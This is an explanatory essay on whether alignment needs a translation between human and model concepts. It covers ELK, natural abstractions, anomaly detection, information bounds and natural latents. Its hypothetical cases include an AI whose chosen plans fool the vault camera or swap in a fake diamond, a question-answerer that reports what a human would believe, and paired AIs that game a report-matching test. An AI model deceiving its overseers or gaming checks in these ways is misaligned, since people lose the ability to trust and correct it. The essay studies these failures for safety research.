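# Can AI alignment avoid translating between human concepts and a model's concepts?

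## The question, with the concepts it rests on

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Every alignment plan has to connect something people care about to what the system computes or does, whether through a written rule, a camera, a monitor that raises an alarm, or a set of examples that people have checked. People state what they want in human concepts, such as "safe" or "honest", but a neural network trained on data may use quite different ones. Many researchers therefore see translation between the two as a central problem in alignment, and some hope for methods that don't need it. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on what "translation" means.

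### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), imagine a building full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever burglar, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge whether the outcome in the predicted footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one that the second model scores highly.

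Some of those sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with a fake on the pedestal or a doctored camera, and the humans would approve it because the footage would look just as it does when nobody has touched the diamond. But the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly unless its computation accounted for the tampering somewhere. The computation therefore contains the fact the owner needs in some form, and the difficulty is extracting it.

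The owner and the predictor each have a world model, an internal representation used to predict what will happen. Christiano and colleagues simplify by treating both models as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. A world model's ontology is the set of variables, or concepts, it is built from. A few variables are observed directly, like the pixels of the image. Most are latent, meaning they can only be inferred. For the owner, "the diamond is in the vault" is latent because the owner infers it from the camera image.

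The predictor may have no such variable. In an example from the report, the owner has one variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. Translation is easy here because "diamond" is still a possible value of the predictor's variables. A program can loop over the points, find the diamond, and look up which of the owner's options covers that spot. But a predictor might instead track only atoms, or forecast human affairs from alien principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues think the tidy physics cases are unlikely and worry most about messy mismatches, where a person would not recognise the model's internal structure as an abstraction. In the worst case, the net that predicts best drops familiar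 variables like "diamond" and "robber".

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" studies the worst case, so it rejects a training strategy if it can conceive of one way the strategy could fail, however improbable. Its vault example therefore shows that a mismatch between human concepts and a model's concepts could happen and would be dangerous, but not whether real models have one. The report acknowledges that large language models may think mostly in human concepts.

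A translation step is any point where a scheme must match something people state or judge to the model's concepts or behaviour. An interface is the concrete place where this happens. In the vault, the interface is a human verdict on a predicted picture. This is a bad interface because the verdict concerns the picture, while the owner cares about the diamond. The owner could add a component that answers questions about the room, but it might learn to be a human simulator, which gives the answer a human viewer would give, instead of a direct translator, which gives the answer the predictor's own computation supports.

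### Caring about what one cannot observe

The problem extends beyond diamonds. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that nearly everything people value is a latent variable in their world models. He takes an idealised agent that chooses actions to maximise expected utility, E[u(X)], where X stands for the variables in its world model. The utility u depends on trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever on photon counts at the retina. The agent wants u(X) itself to be high, and the expectation is only its estimate of that value. It may never learn the actual value. For example, someone can want a person who vanished ten years ago to be living happily somewhere and never find out whether they are.

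Suppose an AI tries to learn someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of these worlds a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures reveal it only where news broadcasts happened to cover it. The person ranks those worlds low but misses the genocide in the others. From such rankings the AI could learn that people object to seeing mass graves on the news, rather than to the genocide itself. Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead also fails, because they cannot foresee all the effects, and some actions may have no place in their world model, as genetic engineering would have had none in a premodern one. People's behaviour is an incomplete guide too, because it depends on their estimates as well as their values, and it doesn't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

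An AI cannot always aim at the real thing a person values instead of the person's estimate of it, because the real thing may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who cares whether ghosts are actually happy, not just whether she thinks they are, but there are no ghosts. A latent variable has a definite role inside its own model and may have no counterpart outside it. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the world, or in another mind's world model, correspond to a given latent variable, if any do, and to say what "correspond" means. An AI that plans with the human's world model inherits its mistakes, but if it plans with its own, better model, the things the human values may not be defined there.

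How bad this is depends on how many of our concepts are like "ghost", and Wentworth thinks plenty are not. "Tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern. The ideal agent is a crude stand-in for a person, but people seem to face the same conflict between wanting the real thing and having only a concept of it.

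### Alignment as translation

Wentworth also made a broader argument in 2020. Suppose computing power and data became so cheap that software had a nearly perfect model of the physical world, down to the molecules. The main thing we would still lack is a way to say what we want. The model would contain every molecule of a cat without needing a variable for "cat". On this view, the central problem of alignment is translating between human abstractions and the structure of the model without losing the meaning. The argument applies even if the AI has no goals of its own, because a tool that can make large, fast, irreversible changes is dangerous if its instructions mean something other than what its users think they mean.

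Having the AI do the translating still requires someone to convey the task to it correctly. Wentworth compares this approach to teaching English to Korean speakers by pointing at trees and saying "tree" without telling them that they are in a language lesson. One sentence of Korean would explain this, but somebody has to get that sentence right first. More examples don't remove the difficulty, because any procedure for generalising from examples already assumes some answer to how one should translate. Rewards don't remove it either, because whoever gives them must be able to tell a good translation from a bad one.

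One practical reply to Wentworth is to keep the AI slow and its actions reversible, stop it when it misunderstands, and use each improved version to help build the next. That might remove 95% of the trouble. Wentworth answers that most of the risk lies in the remaining cases, which testing is also least likely to reveal. He adds that a translation that is 95% accurate can't be used to correct itself, so the correction needs some other source of truth. Defenders of the practical approach say that trying things and looking at the results provides one. The two sides disagreed about where failures lie, and neither had much data on it.

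Other critics accept that a capable model will have our concepts, but think the difficulty is getting it to act on them. A model might understand "keep the diamond safe" as well as any guard does and still not do it. Wentworth responds that it is not enough for a model to contain a concept, because people must also be able to identify that concept in order to direct the model at it. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), his account of his research programme, treats understanding abstraction as a bottleneck on many otherwise unrelated routes to alignment, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still does.

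### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Translation would be far easier if different minds arrived at the same concepts on their own. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world's structure leads many different minds, human and artificial, to roughly the same concepts. The standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so almost everything an observer knew about individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. Because this follows from how gases behave, it holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

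Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that most physical systems allow a short summary of the information about them that matters far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and the third is that a wide variety of minds learn them. The gas example supports the first claim but is little evidence about whether "justice" is that sort of concept. A commenter on Wentworth's piece raised roughly this objection, arguing that "tree" depends mostly on trees, while "justice" probably also depends on human social instincts and the accidents of evolution that produced them.

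In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers a world where the hypothesis fails so badly that human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's ontology. Instruction-following then fails too, because the AI has no faithful internal representation of the instructions. An AI that cares about keeping "humans" around cares about its own version of them, and may replace us with something that fits that version and needs fewer resources. Wentworth put the probability of such a world at perhaps 10–20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whose views the essay tries to reconstruct, replied that the mismatch would vary by concept. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand", and he counts human values among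 these. He also worries that machine learning may be unable to robustly point an AI in *any* intended direction, even where a mapping exists.

*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be a function of another's. How often real concepts meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### Doing without shared concepts

A concept-agnostic approach is meant to work even if the model's concepts are unlike ours. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes one for the vault example. The method starts with situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. It then looks for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal computation, of why the predictor predicts a steady image of a diamond in those situations. When a new plan also leads to a predicted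 image of a diamond, the method checks whether the same explanation still accounts for it. If a robber has swapped in a fake between two frames of video, the image persists for a different reason, and the check should fail.

The proposal doesn't require anyone to find the concept "diamond" inside the predictor, which could represent the world in terms of solid objects or atoms. Its appeal is that it might still work as a safeguard if the natural abstraction hypothesis fails. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the proposal had large gaps. The center did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and it thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible.

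Someone also has to assemble the collection of situations. It is a trusted input, meaning something the scheme takes to be sound and does not check, and the person who assembled it used the human concept "the diamond is really there" to decide what went in. So has the scheme avoided translation, or has the translation moved into the choice of data? People who say that translation is unavoidable tend to run together three claims:

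1. Information about what people care about must enter the system somewhere.
2. Somebody, or some training process, must build an explicit mapping between human concepts and the model's concepts.
3. That mapping must stay correct off-distribution, in situations unlike those the system was trained or tested on.

The following sections test these claims separately, one kind of interface at a time, because evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

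Nothing in physics marks the diamond as worth guarding and the pedestal as not, so it is hard to deny that information about what to guard must enter somewhere. But the anomaly check suggests that it can enter without an explicit mapping. It enters through the choice of situations, and no one ever writes down or trains a function from the predictor's variables to "the diamond is in the vault".

An explicit mapping can be perfect in training and wrong later. Suppose the program that loops over points in space uses a predictor whose variables record only the kind of material at each point. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica that matches it atom for atom, the program will still report a diamond in the vault. The anomaly check, if it worked, should catch this theft, since the atoms are no longer in place for the usual reason. Here the method with no map of the concept would do better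 than the method with one. It still has its own version of the third requirement, though. What counts as "normal" in the collected situations must keep matching what the owner cares about when the situations change.

An objective can stay correct without being exact. *The Plan − 2023 Version* shows this with some simple arithmetic. Let U be what people really want and V the objective they manage to give the system, and suppose the two differ by at most ε in every situation. Let x be the outcome that maximises V, and y the one that maximises U. Then U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε. However hard the system optimises V, the result falls short of the best achievable U by at most 2ε. The guarantee disappears if V is badly wrong in even one region. A Soviet factory paid by the number of nails turns out useless thumbtacks, because number was a fair measure of output only for a factory making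 ordinary nails. The vault's search procedure has the same weakness, because it looks for the footage that scores best, whether the plan behind it stops the thief or only fools the camera.

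## What must pass from humans to a model, and what need not

There is a short argument that information about human values must enter an AI system somewhere. People's values influence the inputs to training, the inputs fix the model, and the model fixes the behaviour. Each link in this chain depends on the earlier ones only through the link just before it. For any such chain, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

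I(values; behaviour) ≤ I(values; inputs),

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. So behaviour carries no more information about values than the inputs did. A better training algorithm can make better use of that information, but it can't add any.

For this to hold, "inputs" must include the training data, the objective, the architecture, and whatever the system reads or observes while it runs. *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning, argues that human supervision enters even "unsupervised" models through their data and learning objectives. An engineer who trains five models and keeps the one she likes best has also passed on some information about what she wants.

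A system that does nothing is an exception to this argument, because it needs no information about values and may still be perfectly safe. So is a system whose best action would be the same whatever people wanted. The inequality therefore constrains only systems whose right behaviour depends on what people want, which includes most useful systems.

Suppose a person has one of eight equally likely goals and sends a message to a machine, which then pursues one of the eight. Identifying the person's goal takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A two-bit message has only four possible values, and the machine pursues one goal for each value, so it pursues the right goal at most half the time.

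Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, extends this sort of reasoning to human feedback. A person's values shape their judgements, which shape the feedback they give, and the information that gets through is at most what the narrower of the two stages allows. If there are M equally likely targets, any wrong choice counts as a complete failure, and C bits get through, then the chance of error is at least 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M. With 1,024 targets and two bits, the machine fails at least 70% of the time. (The bound is loose. With eight targets it gives zero, although simple counting gives one half.)

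Cao concludes that adding more labels can't lower this floor. That is true in Cao's model, where each target comes with a single feedback message and each new label concerns a new target. But a person whose goal stays the same can answer several questions about it, and five well-chosen questions with two-bit answers are enough to identify one target among 1,024. Narrow feedback can therefore convey a fixed set of values, though slowly.

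### A complete message and the wrong codebook

Suppose the person with eight possible goals sends a perfect three-bit message. The machine looks it up in a codebook that matches each message to a different goal, but every match is wrong. The machine therefore never does what the person wanted, though its behaviour still carries all three bits. An onlooker who had the codebook could work out the person's exact goal from that behaviour.

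There are 8! = 40,320 ways to pair eight messages with eight goals, so if all of them are equally likely, specifying the codebook takes log₂(8!), or about 15.3 bits. Telling the machine that every entry in its codebook is wrong provides only about 1.4 of those bits. The person has to supply the codebook only once, but its size grows quickly with the number of goals. With a thousand goals, each message needs about 10 bits and the codebook about 8,500. The person and the machine also need some prior agreement about what a correction means.

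Information and translation are separate requirements. Mutual information doesn't change when someone shuffles the labels, so no amount of it guarantees that the receiver understands. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (2022) includes a similar case, in which a message arrives intact but the receiver misinterprets it because it is ambiguous.

In machine learning, something like the codebook comes from the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that might also fit the data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that inductive bias can still lead a model to a simplistic and dangerous solution. In some cases, Bayesian learning theory predicts that the learner will prefer a simpler, less accurate model to a more accurate, complex one.

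The eight-goal example is pessimistic in one respect, because its goals are unrelated and any pairing looks as good as any other. Real concepts are related in ways that a learner can use to rule out most codebooks. For example, "thief" has more to do with "vault" than with "soup". Software can already learn to translate between two human languages without any paired sentences. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a model and a person may have enough structure in common that specifying the codebook takes much less information than the count in that example.

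In another respect the example is optimistic, because the machine already distinguishes the same eight goals as the person. In *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, Nixon (2026) studies agents with limited memory, each of which groups histories it can't tell apart into a single class. For example, an agent with 16 memory states distinguishes 781 classes, while an agent with one state distinguishes 289. The smaller agent can't preserve the larger agent's intentions unless the larger one sends enough bits to make up the difference. Nixon proves this only where each of the smaller agent's classes is a union of the larger agent's classes. The theorem doesn't cover concepts that only partly overlap, as human and machine concepts might.

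Sharing every distinction doesn't make communication efficient either. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, shows that two rational agents who start with different beliefs can agree on the expected value of an objective, to within ε and with probability at least 1 − δ, in roughly D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the task. Nayebi assumes that both agents use the same set of states and that each knows which states the other can tell apart, so very little remains to translate. But a task with only thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so the guarantee has little practical use.

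### What behaviour leaves open

Perhaps an AI could work out the translation between human concepts and its own by watching people. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses a person's behavior to infer a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. As *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains, any such method also needs a model of how the person gets from preferences to actions. People's actions would reveal a lot about their preferences if they always chose what was best for them, but they forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases.

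Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could infer both parts together by looking for the simplest explanation that fits. Their observer already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. A planner p is a function that turns a reward function R into a policy, and it contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. The pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π. Three odd pairs fit any policy whatsoever:

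- An indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is the negative of the greedy planner's. The person hates everything they do and is as bad as possible at avoiding it.

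Simplicity doesn't rule out these odd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying p to R gives π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. But each odd pair takes only a few extra lines of code to build from π, so all three are close to the minimum. This assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right pair has a very short program.

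They also construct a pair that reverses every preference. For any planner p, define −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. So if one account of a person is correct, another account that is about equally simple gives them the opposite preferences and predicts the same action in every situation. One bit of information would be enough to choose between the two accounts, but we can't get it by observing the person's behavior, however long we observe.

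Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but did not prove, that the correct account is *more* complex than the odd ones. One of their reasons is that a correct account would have to put numbers on every human bias. In one experiment on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the problem with reversed preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture.

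In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he does have them. These two possible reward functions are exact opposites. Looking inside her head might show which one she has, if one part of it estimated the odds from the cards and another from Bob's manner. But an observer would have to know what those parts of her brain represented, which requires the same kind of translation.

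Later work has found similar gaps. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds that produce identical records of a person's past but call for different actions. Any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the records are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner has no regret in the long run, then in general the learner's behaviour reveals only their favourite action in each situation, not how they rank the others. Stronger assumptions give guarantees about the full reward function. One such assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people make mistakes at random but make serious ones less often. However, a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need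 to know the exact value of every option.

Preferences can still be known. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed a different answer in her work on pointing an AI at a person. Asking people what they want helps a great deal, but speech is behaviour too, and someone with reversed preferences and a reversed planner would say the same things. Taking people at their word is therefore itself a normative assumption, and though very plausible, it has to come from outside the observations.

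### A claim that mismatch is inevitable

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) makes the much stronger claim that no specification can capture harm completely, so a mismatch between human and machine concepts of harm is unavoidable. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let S be a system's specification, whether written as rules or learned from data. Young claims to prove that I(O; S) < H(O) whenever harm is external to the specification, where H(O) is the entropy of O, the average number of bits needed to determine O.

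The proof doesn't work because its first step assumes the conclusion. That step is that O is external to the system and therefore contains information that S lacks. It does contradict the second step, that a perfect specification would determine O completely, but a system can have an exact copy of something external to it. If I flip a fair coin in one room and you write down the result in another, your note determines how the coin landed, and the mutual information equals the full one bit of entropy. One could define "external" to mean that the specification doesn't determine O, but then the theorem would be true by definition and we would learn nothing about harm from it.

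Young also argues that because people mean different things by "harm", O has some entropy, and S must therefore miss part of it. This doesn't follow, because the coin has entropy too and the note misses none of it. Young offers I(O; S) ≤ H(O) as a testable prediction, but that inequality holds for any two random variables, so no experiment could refute it.

Some of Young's concerns hold even without the theorem. A doctor may have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which choice does less harm, so there may be no single O for a specification to match. There are also limits on how long a specification can be. An arbitrary classification of situations with 300 yes-or-no features would need a table with more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But human judgements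 about harm are not arbitrary, since they come from brains of limited size, and nobody knows how short an adequate description of them could be.

### The first translation

Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, gave a practical reply to Wentworth's 2020 essay, which was to keep the AI's actions reversible and let each version help build the next. This approach depends on whether a translation that is mostly right can be used to get a better one.

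Wentworth compared this to using a 95% accurate dictionary to ask a Korean-speaking friend for help with translation. You might mean to ask what *you* should say to get an idea across, but instead ask what *your friend* would say. The two questions usually get much the same answer, but with an AI the difference could matter enormously, and you can't tell from the dictionary which one you asked. He therefore thought any correction needs a new source of truth.

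This is right about systematic errors but not about random ones. If a translator makes a random slip 5% of the time, you can ask three times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But mismatched concepts are more like a wrong dictionary entry, which gives the same wrong answer every time you look it up.

Translating back and forth doesn't solve this either. Suppose one AI carries out an instruction in a simulated world, a second reports what happened, and both get a reward if the report matches the instruction. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, the first AI could write the instruction down for the second to read instead of carrying it out. The eight-goal machine could also pass this test with every entry in its codebook wrong, as long as the reporting machine used the same codebook in reverse.

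Shah agreed that his approach shouldn't be expected to work on the first try, and relied on trial and error to supply the new truth. A theorem in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) supports a version of this. The paper studies a user who needs help from a server but doesn't know its language, like a computer that must print an image without knowing the printer's format. If the user can sense whether it is making progress, it can try one interpretation after another and drop those that fail. It will eventually succeed with any server that could have helped some user, so the two sides don't need a shared language at the start. Goldreich and colleagues also prove that some such ability to sense success is necessary for goals that must be achieved in a single finite session.

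But the search can take a great many attempts. Suppose the server ignores any message that doesn't begin with a secret ℓ-bit password. For any strategy the user adopts, there is a password that forces at least 2^((ℓ−3)/2) errors, which is about a million for a 43-bit password. *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (Juba and Sudan, 2011) looks for a more efficient method for when the user and the server have compatible beliefs. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it would help for a similar reason, since a user who knows roughly how the other side thinks has fewer interpretations to try.

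A misprinted page is also easy to notice and does no damage. In the vault, the owner checks on the diamond through a camera, so a good enough fake would look like the real thing. Checking is more reliable for some computational problems, where a weak computer can query a powerful one in a way that exposes false answers with high probability, even when the answers are chosen to deceive it. Nobody has a comparable procedure for checking whether the diamond is really there.

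Wentworth expected trials to miss the worst errors, and he also doubted that the improvements would add up. If solving 95% of the problems yields only 10% of the value, the resulting system might help its builders solve 96%, and the next one 96.5%. Shah's intuition was that things would go better, though he said he had no good arguments for it.

### Reducing reliance or moving it

A scheme can need less translation than another without needing none. The sections that follow use a test of their own, which doesn't come from any of the works above. A scheme reduces its reliance on shared concepts if at least one of these is true:

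1. Fewer or simpler concepts have to match. It may be easier to agree on "this door is shut" than on "nobody has harmed anyone".
2. The concepts have to match over a narrower range of situations, such as those that people have already examined.
3. Small errors are tolerable, as they are when the system's objective never differs from the true one by more than a small amount.
4. Errors become visible while there is still time to correct them.

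Otherwise, the scheme has only moved the reliance elsewhere. Suppose the vault's owner replaces the camera with an AI that writes a description of the room. If the owner has no way to check the description, this meets none of the four conditions. The AI and the owner must still mean the same thing by "the diamond is in the vault", under every plan the search might produce. The owner could still lose the diamond through a small misunderstanding, and a false description would read just like a true one.

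## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

Two models can make identical predictions using different hidden variables. Suppose two lamps are each lit half the time and match each other 90% of the time. Alice explains this with a hidden switch that the left lamp always matches and the right lamp matches 90% of the time. Bob's explanation is the same with the lamps swapped. In a third model, each lamp independently fails to match the switch about 5.3% of the time. All three models predict the lamps equally well, so nobody can choose between them by watching the lamps. But when Alice thinks the switch is on, Bob thinks it is off 10% of the time.

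This problem is called indeterminacy, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made it famous. It matters for AI because training often tests little more than a network's predictions. Even if a network predicted the footage from the vault perfectly, we couldn't tell from its predictions which latent variables it had used.

In practice, people seem to get around the problem. *Natural Latents* points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which is far too few to single out one meaning among all the conceivable ones, so they must have narrowed down the candidates before they heard the word. When two people talk, then, most of the translation between their concepts is already settled. Whether this is also true of a person and a neural network depends partly on the world and partly on the network.

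### Carrying a goal into a new model

An AI can face the translation problem within its own mind when it replaces its model of the world with a better one. Peter de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

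The programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about the outside world, and the agent might manipulate its inputs instead of changing that world. Similarly, the vault's owner cares about what is in the vault, and an agent might tamper with the camera.

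De Blanc's own method keeps the old goal and translates the new model back into the old one. The goal is a utility function U that scores the states of the old ontology, O₀. The method looks for a map φ from each state of the new ontology, O₁, to a probability distribution over the old states. The agent then scores a new state by the average utility of the old states, weighted by their probabilities, which de Blanc writes as U ∘ φ.

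To choose φ, he also looks for a second map, from the old states to the new ones, and he wants each model to be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Translated states should also lead to the same sensor readings. A computer search adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can. He measures mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

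De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The best result from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells. The translated goal gives the right end a score of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

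Suppose, though, that the agent's goal had been to stand in the third cell from the left. The same map sends the new fourth cell to the old third one, so the agent would stand in the fourth cell. The old goal doesn't show whether its programmers meant "third from the left" or "next to the right end", because these were the same place in the old corridor.

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, it takes too much computation for large ones, and the search can get stuck on any of several solutions. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. That assumption helps a lot in the corridor, because the signal for "right end" means the same thing before and after the change.

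Another difficulty is that the search always returns some map, even if nothing in the new model corresponds to what the agent cared about. The remaining mismatch measures how badly the two models fit overall, so it could be small even if the map mistranslates what the agent cared about.

### A condition that guarantees translation

John Wentworth and David Lorell wanted a guaranteed translation rather than a best fit. In *Natural Latents*, Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on the probability of every possible pair of observations, but they may explain the observations with different latent variables, A for Alice and B for Bob. Alice wants to be sure that A is a function of B, whatever latent Bob uses, so that anyone who knew B could in principle work out A.

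The answer involves two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so that once you know it, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the bias is a mediator, because the rolls are independent once you know it.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough by itself to determine the latent. The colour of a bike is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bike, to the extent that any one patch reveals it.

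A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives nearly the same temperature reading, and distant chunks have almost nothing else in common.

The main theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose B is a mediator and A is redundant, so A = f(X₁) = g(X₂) for some functions f and g. Given any value of B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. So A has only one possible value for each value of B, which means A is a function of B.

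Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents are mediators, since a good model should explain how its observations are related. If A is also redundant, it is natural, and by the theorem, Alice can recover it from B. If B is natural too, each latent determines the other.

Naturality is also necessary for the guarantee, because Bob can use any mediator, including X₁ itself. X₁ is a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing from seeing it again. For A to be a function of this latent, X₁ alone must determine A. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ alone must determine A too, which makes A redundant. The two models of the lamps are an example, since Alice's switch always matches the left lamp and Bob's always matches the right one.

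Real concepts will meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has an approximate version. Let ε_med be the error in mediation. Let ε_red be the error in redundancy, which is the most uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after seeing just one of the observations. Then someone who knows B has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty left about A.

*Natural Latents* gives an example with 2,000 coin flips. Carol's coin could have any bias from 0 to 1, all equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is only approximately redundant, because a nearly fair coin can give mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the next. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty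 about the first batch's median. That figure is plausible because the median is hard to predict only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time.

The theorem therefore implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. (Counting each batch's error separately halves this to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.) So a mind that tracks the bias nearly always also has the cruder concept "mostly heads". The reverse isn't true, because a coin that lands mostly heads could have a bias of 0.6 or 0.9.

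The lamps come out much worse. Alice's switch is a fair bit that one lamp shows exactly and the other misreports 10% of the time. Someone who sees only the unreliable lamp is left with

0.1 log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty, out of a single bit. The loss is real, because Bob's switch carries no more information about Alice's than the unreliable lamp does. An error rate of 10% sounds small, but it uses up nearly half of the information that the translation was supposed to preserve.

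More evidence helps a lot. With five lamps on each side instead of one, each wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, either side alone would leave only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty. This suggests that concepts with many separate traces in the world, like trees and temperatures, should translate well. Concepts whose traces can all go wrong together are less safe, as when a good enough fake diamond looks real on every camera in the vault.

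### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree about the probabilities of what they will observe, though they may disagree about other things. But people often build an AI because it predicts better than they do. The vault's predictor may forecast that a strange sequence of actions will end with a perfectly steady picture of a diamond, when the owner has no idea what to expect. The theorem doesn't cover such cases, which are the ones the owner should worry about most.

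A latent can also stop being natural when circumstances change. Normally, a camera and a scale under the pedestal both show whether the diamond is there, so its presence is close to a natural latent over the two readings. Once a search procedure starts looking for plans that fool the camera, the picture no longer determines whether the diamond is there, so the theorem's conditions are no longer met.

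Alice and Bob must also divide their observations in the same way. If they divide a photograph of a bike into small patches, several patches show the bike's colour, so the colour is redundant. If they divide it into the bike and the background, only one part shows the colour. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree, or converge, on *some* division, but don't say how. This agreement is an interface, because someone has to match the observations people treat as separate with those the model treats as separate. The matching may be easy for patches of an image or days in a record. But separating "what happened to Anna" from "what happened to Tom" already requires the concept of a person.

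Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a mapping exists. *Natural Latents* acknowledges that the agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. A mapping can also exist but be too difficult to compute in practice. If someone encrypts messages with a fixed key, each ciphertext maps to exactly one message, but people without the key can't feasibly compute that mapping. Tools that turn a network's internal activity into text are one way to look for the mapping between a model's concepts and human ones.

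Suppose Alice's latent is a person's reward function R and Bob's is −R, the reversed preferences that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Each can be computed exactly from the other, so the two latents are perfectly translatable by the theorem's standard. Yet an AI that mistook Bob's latent for Alice's would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

The theorem also does not show that human values are natural latents. Some pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation determines some shared quantity and the two observations are independent once that quantity is known.

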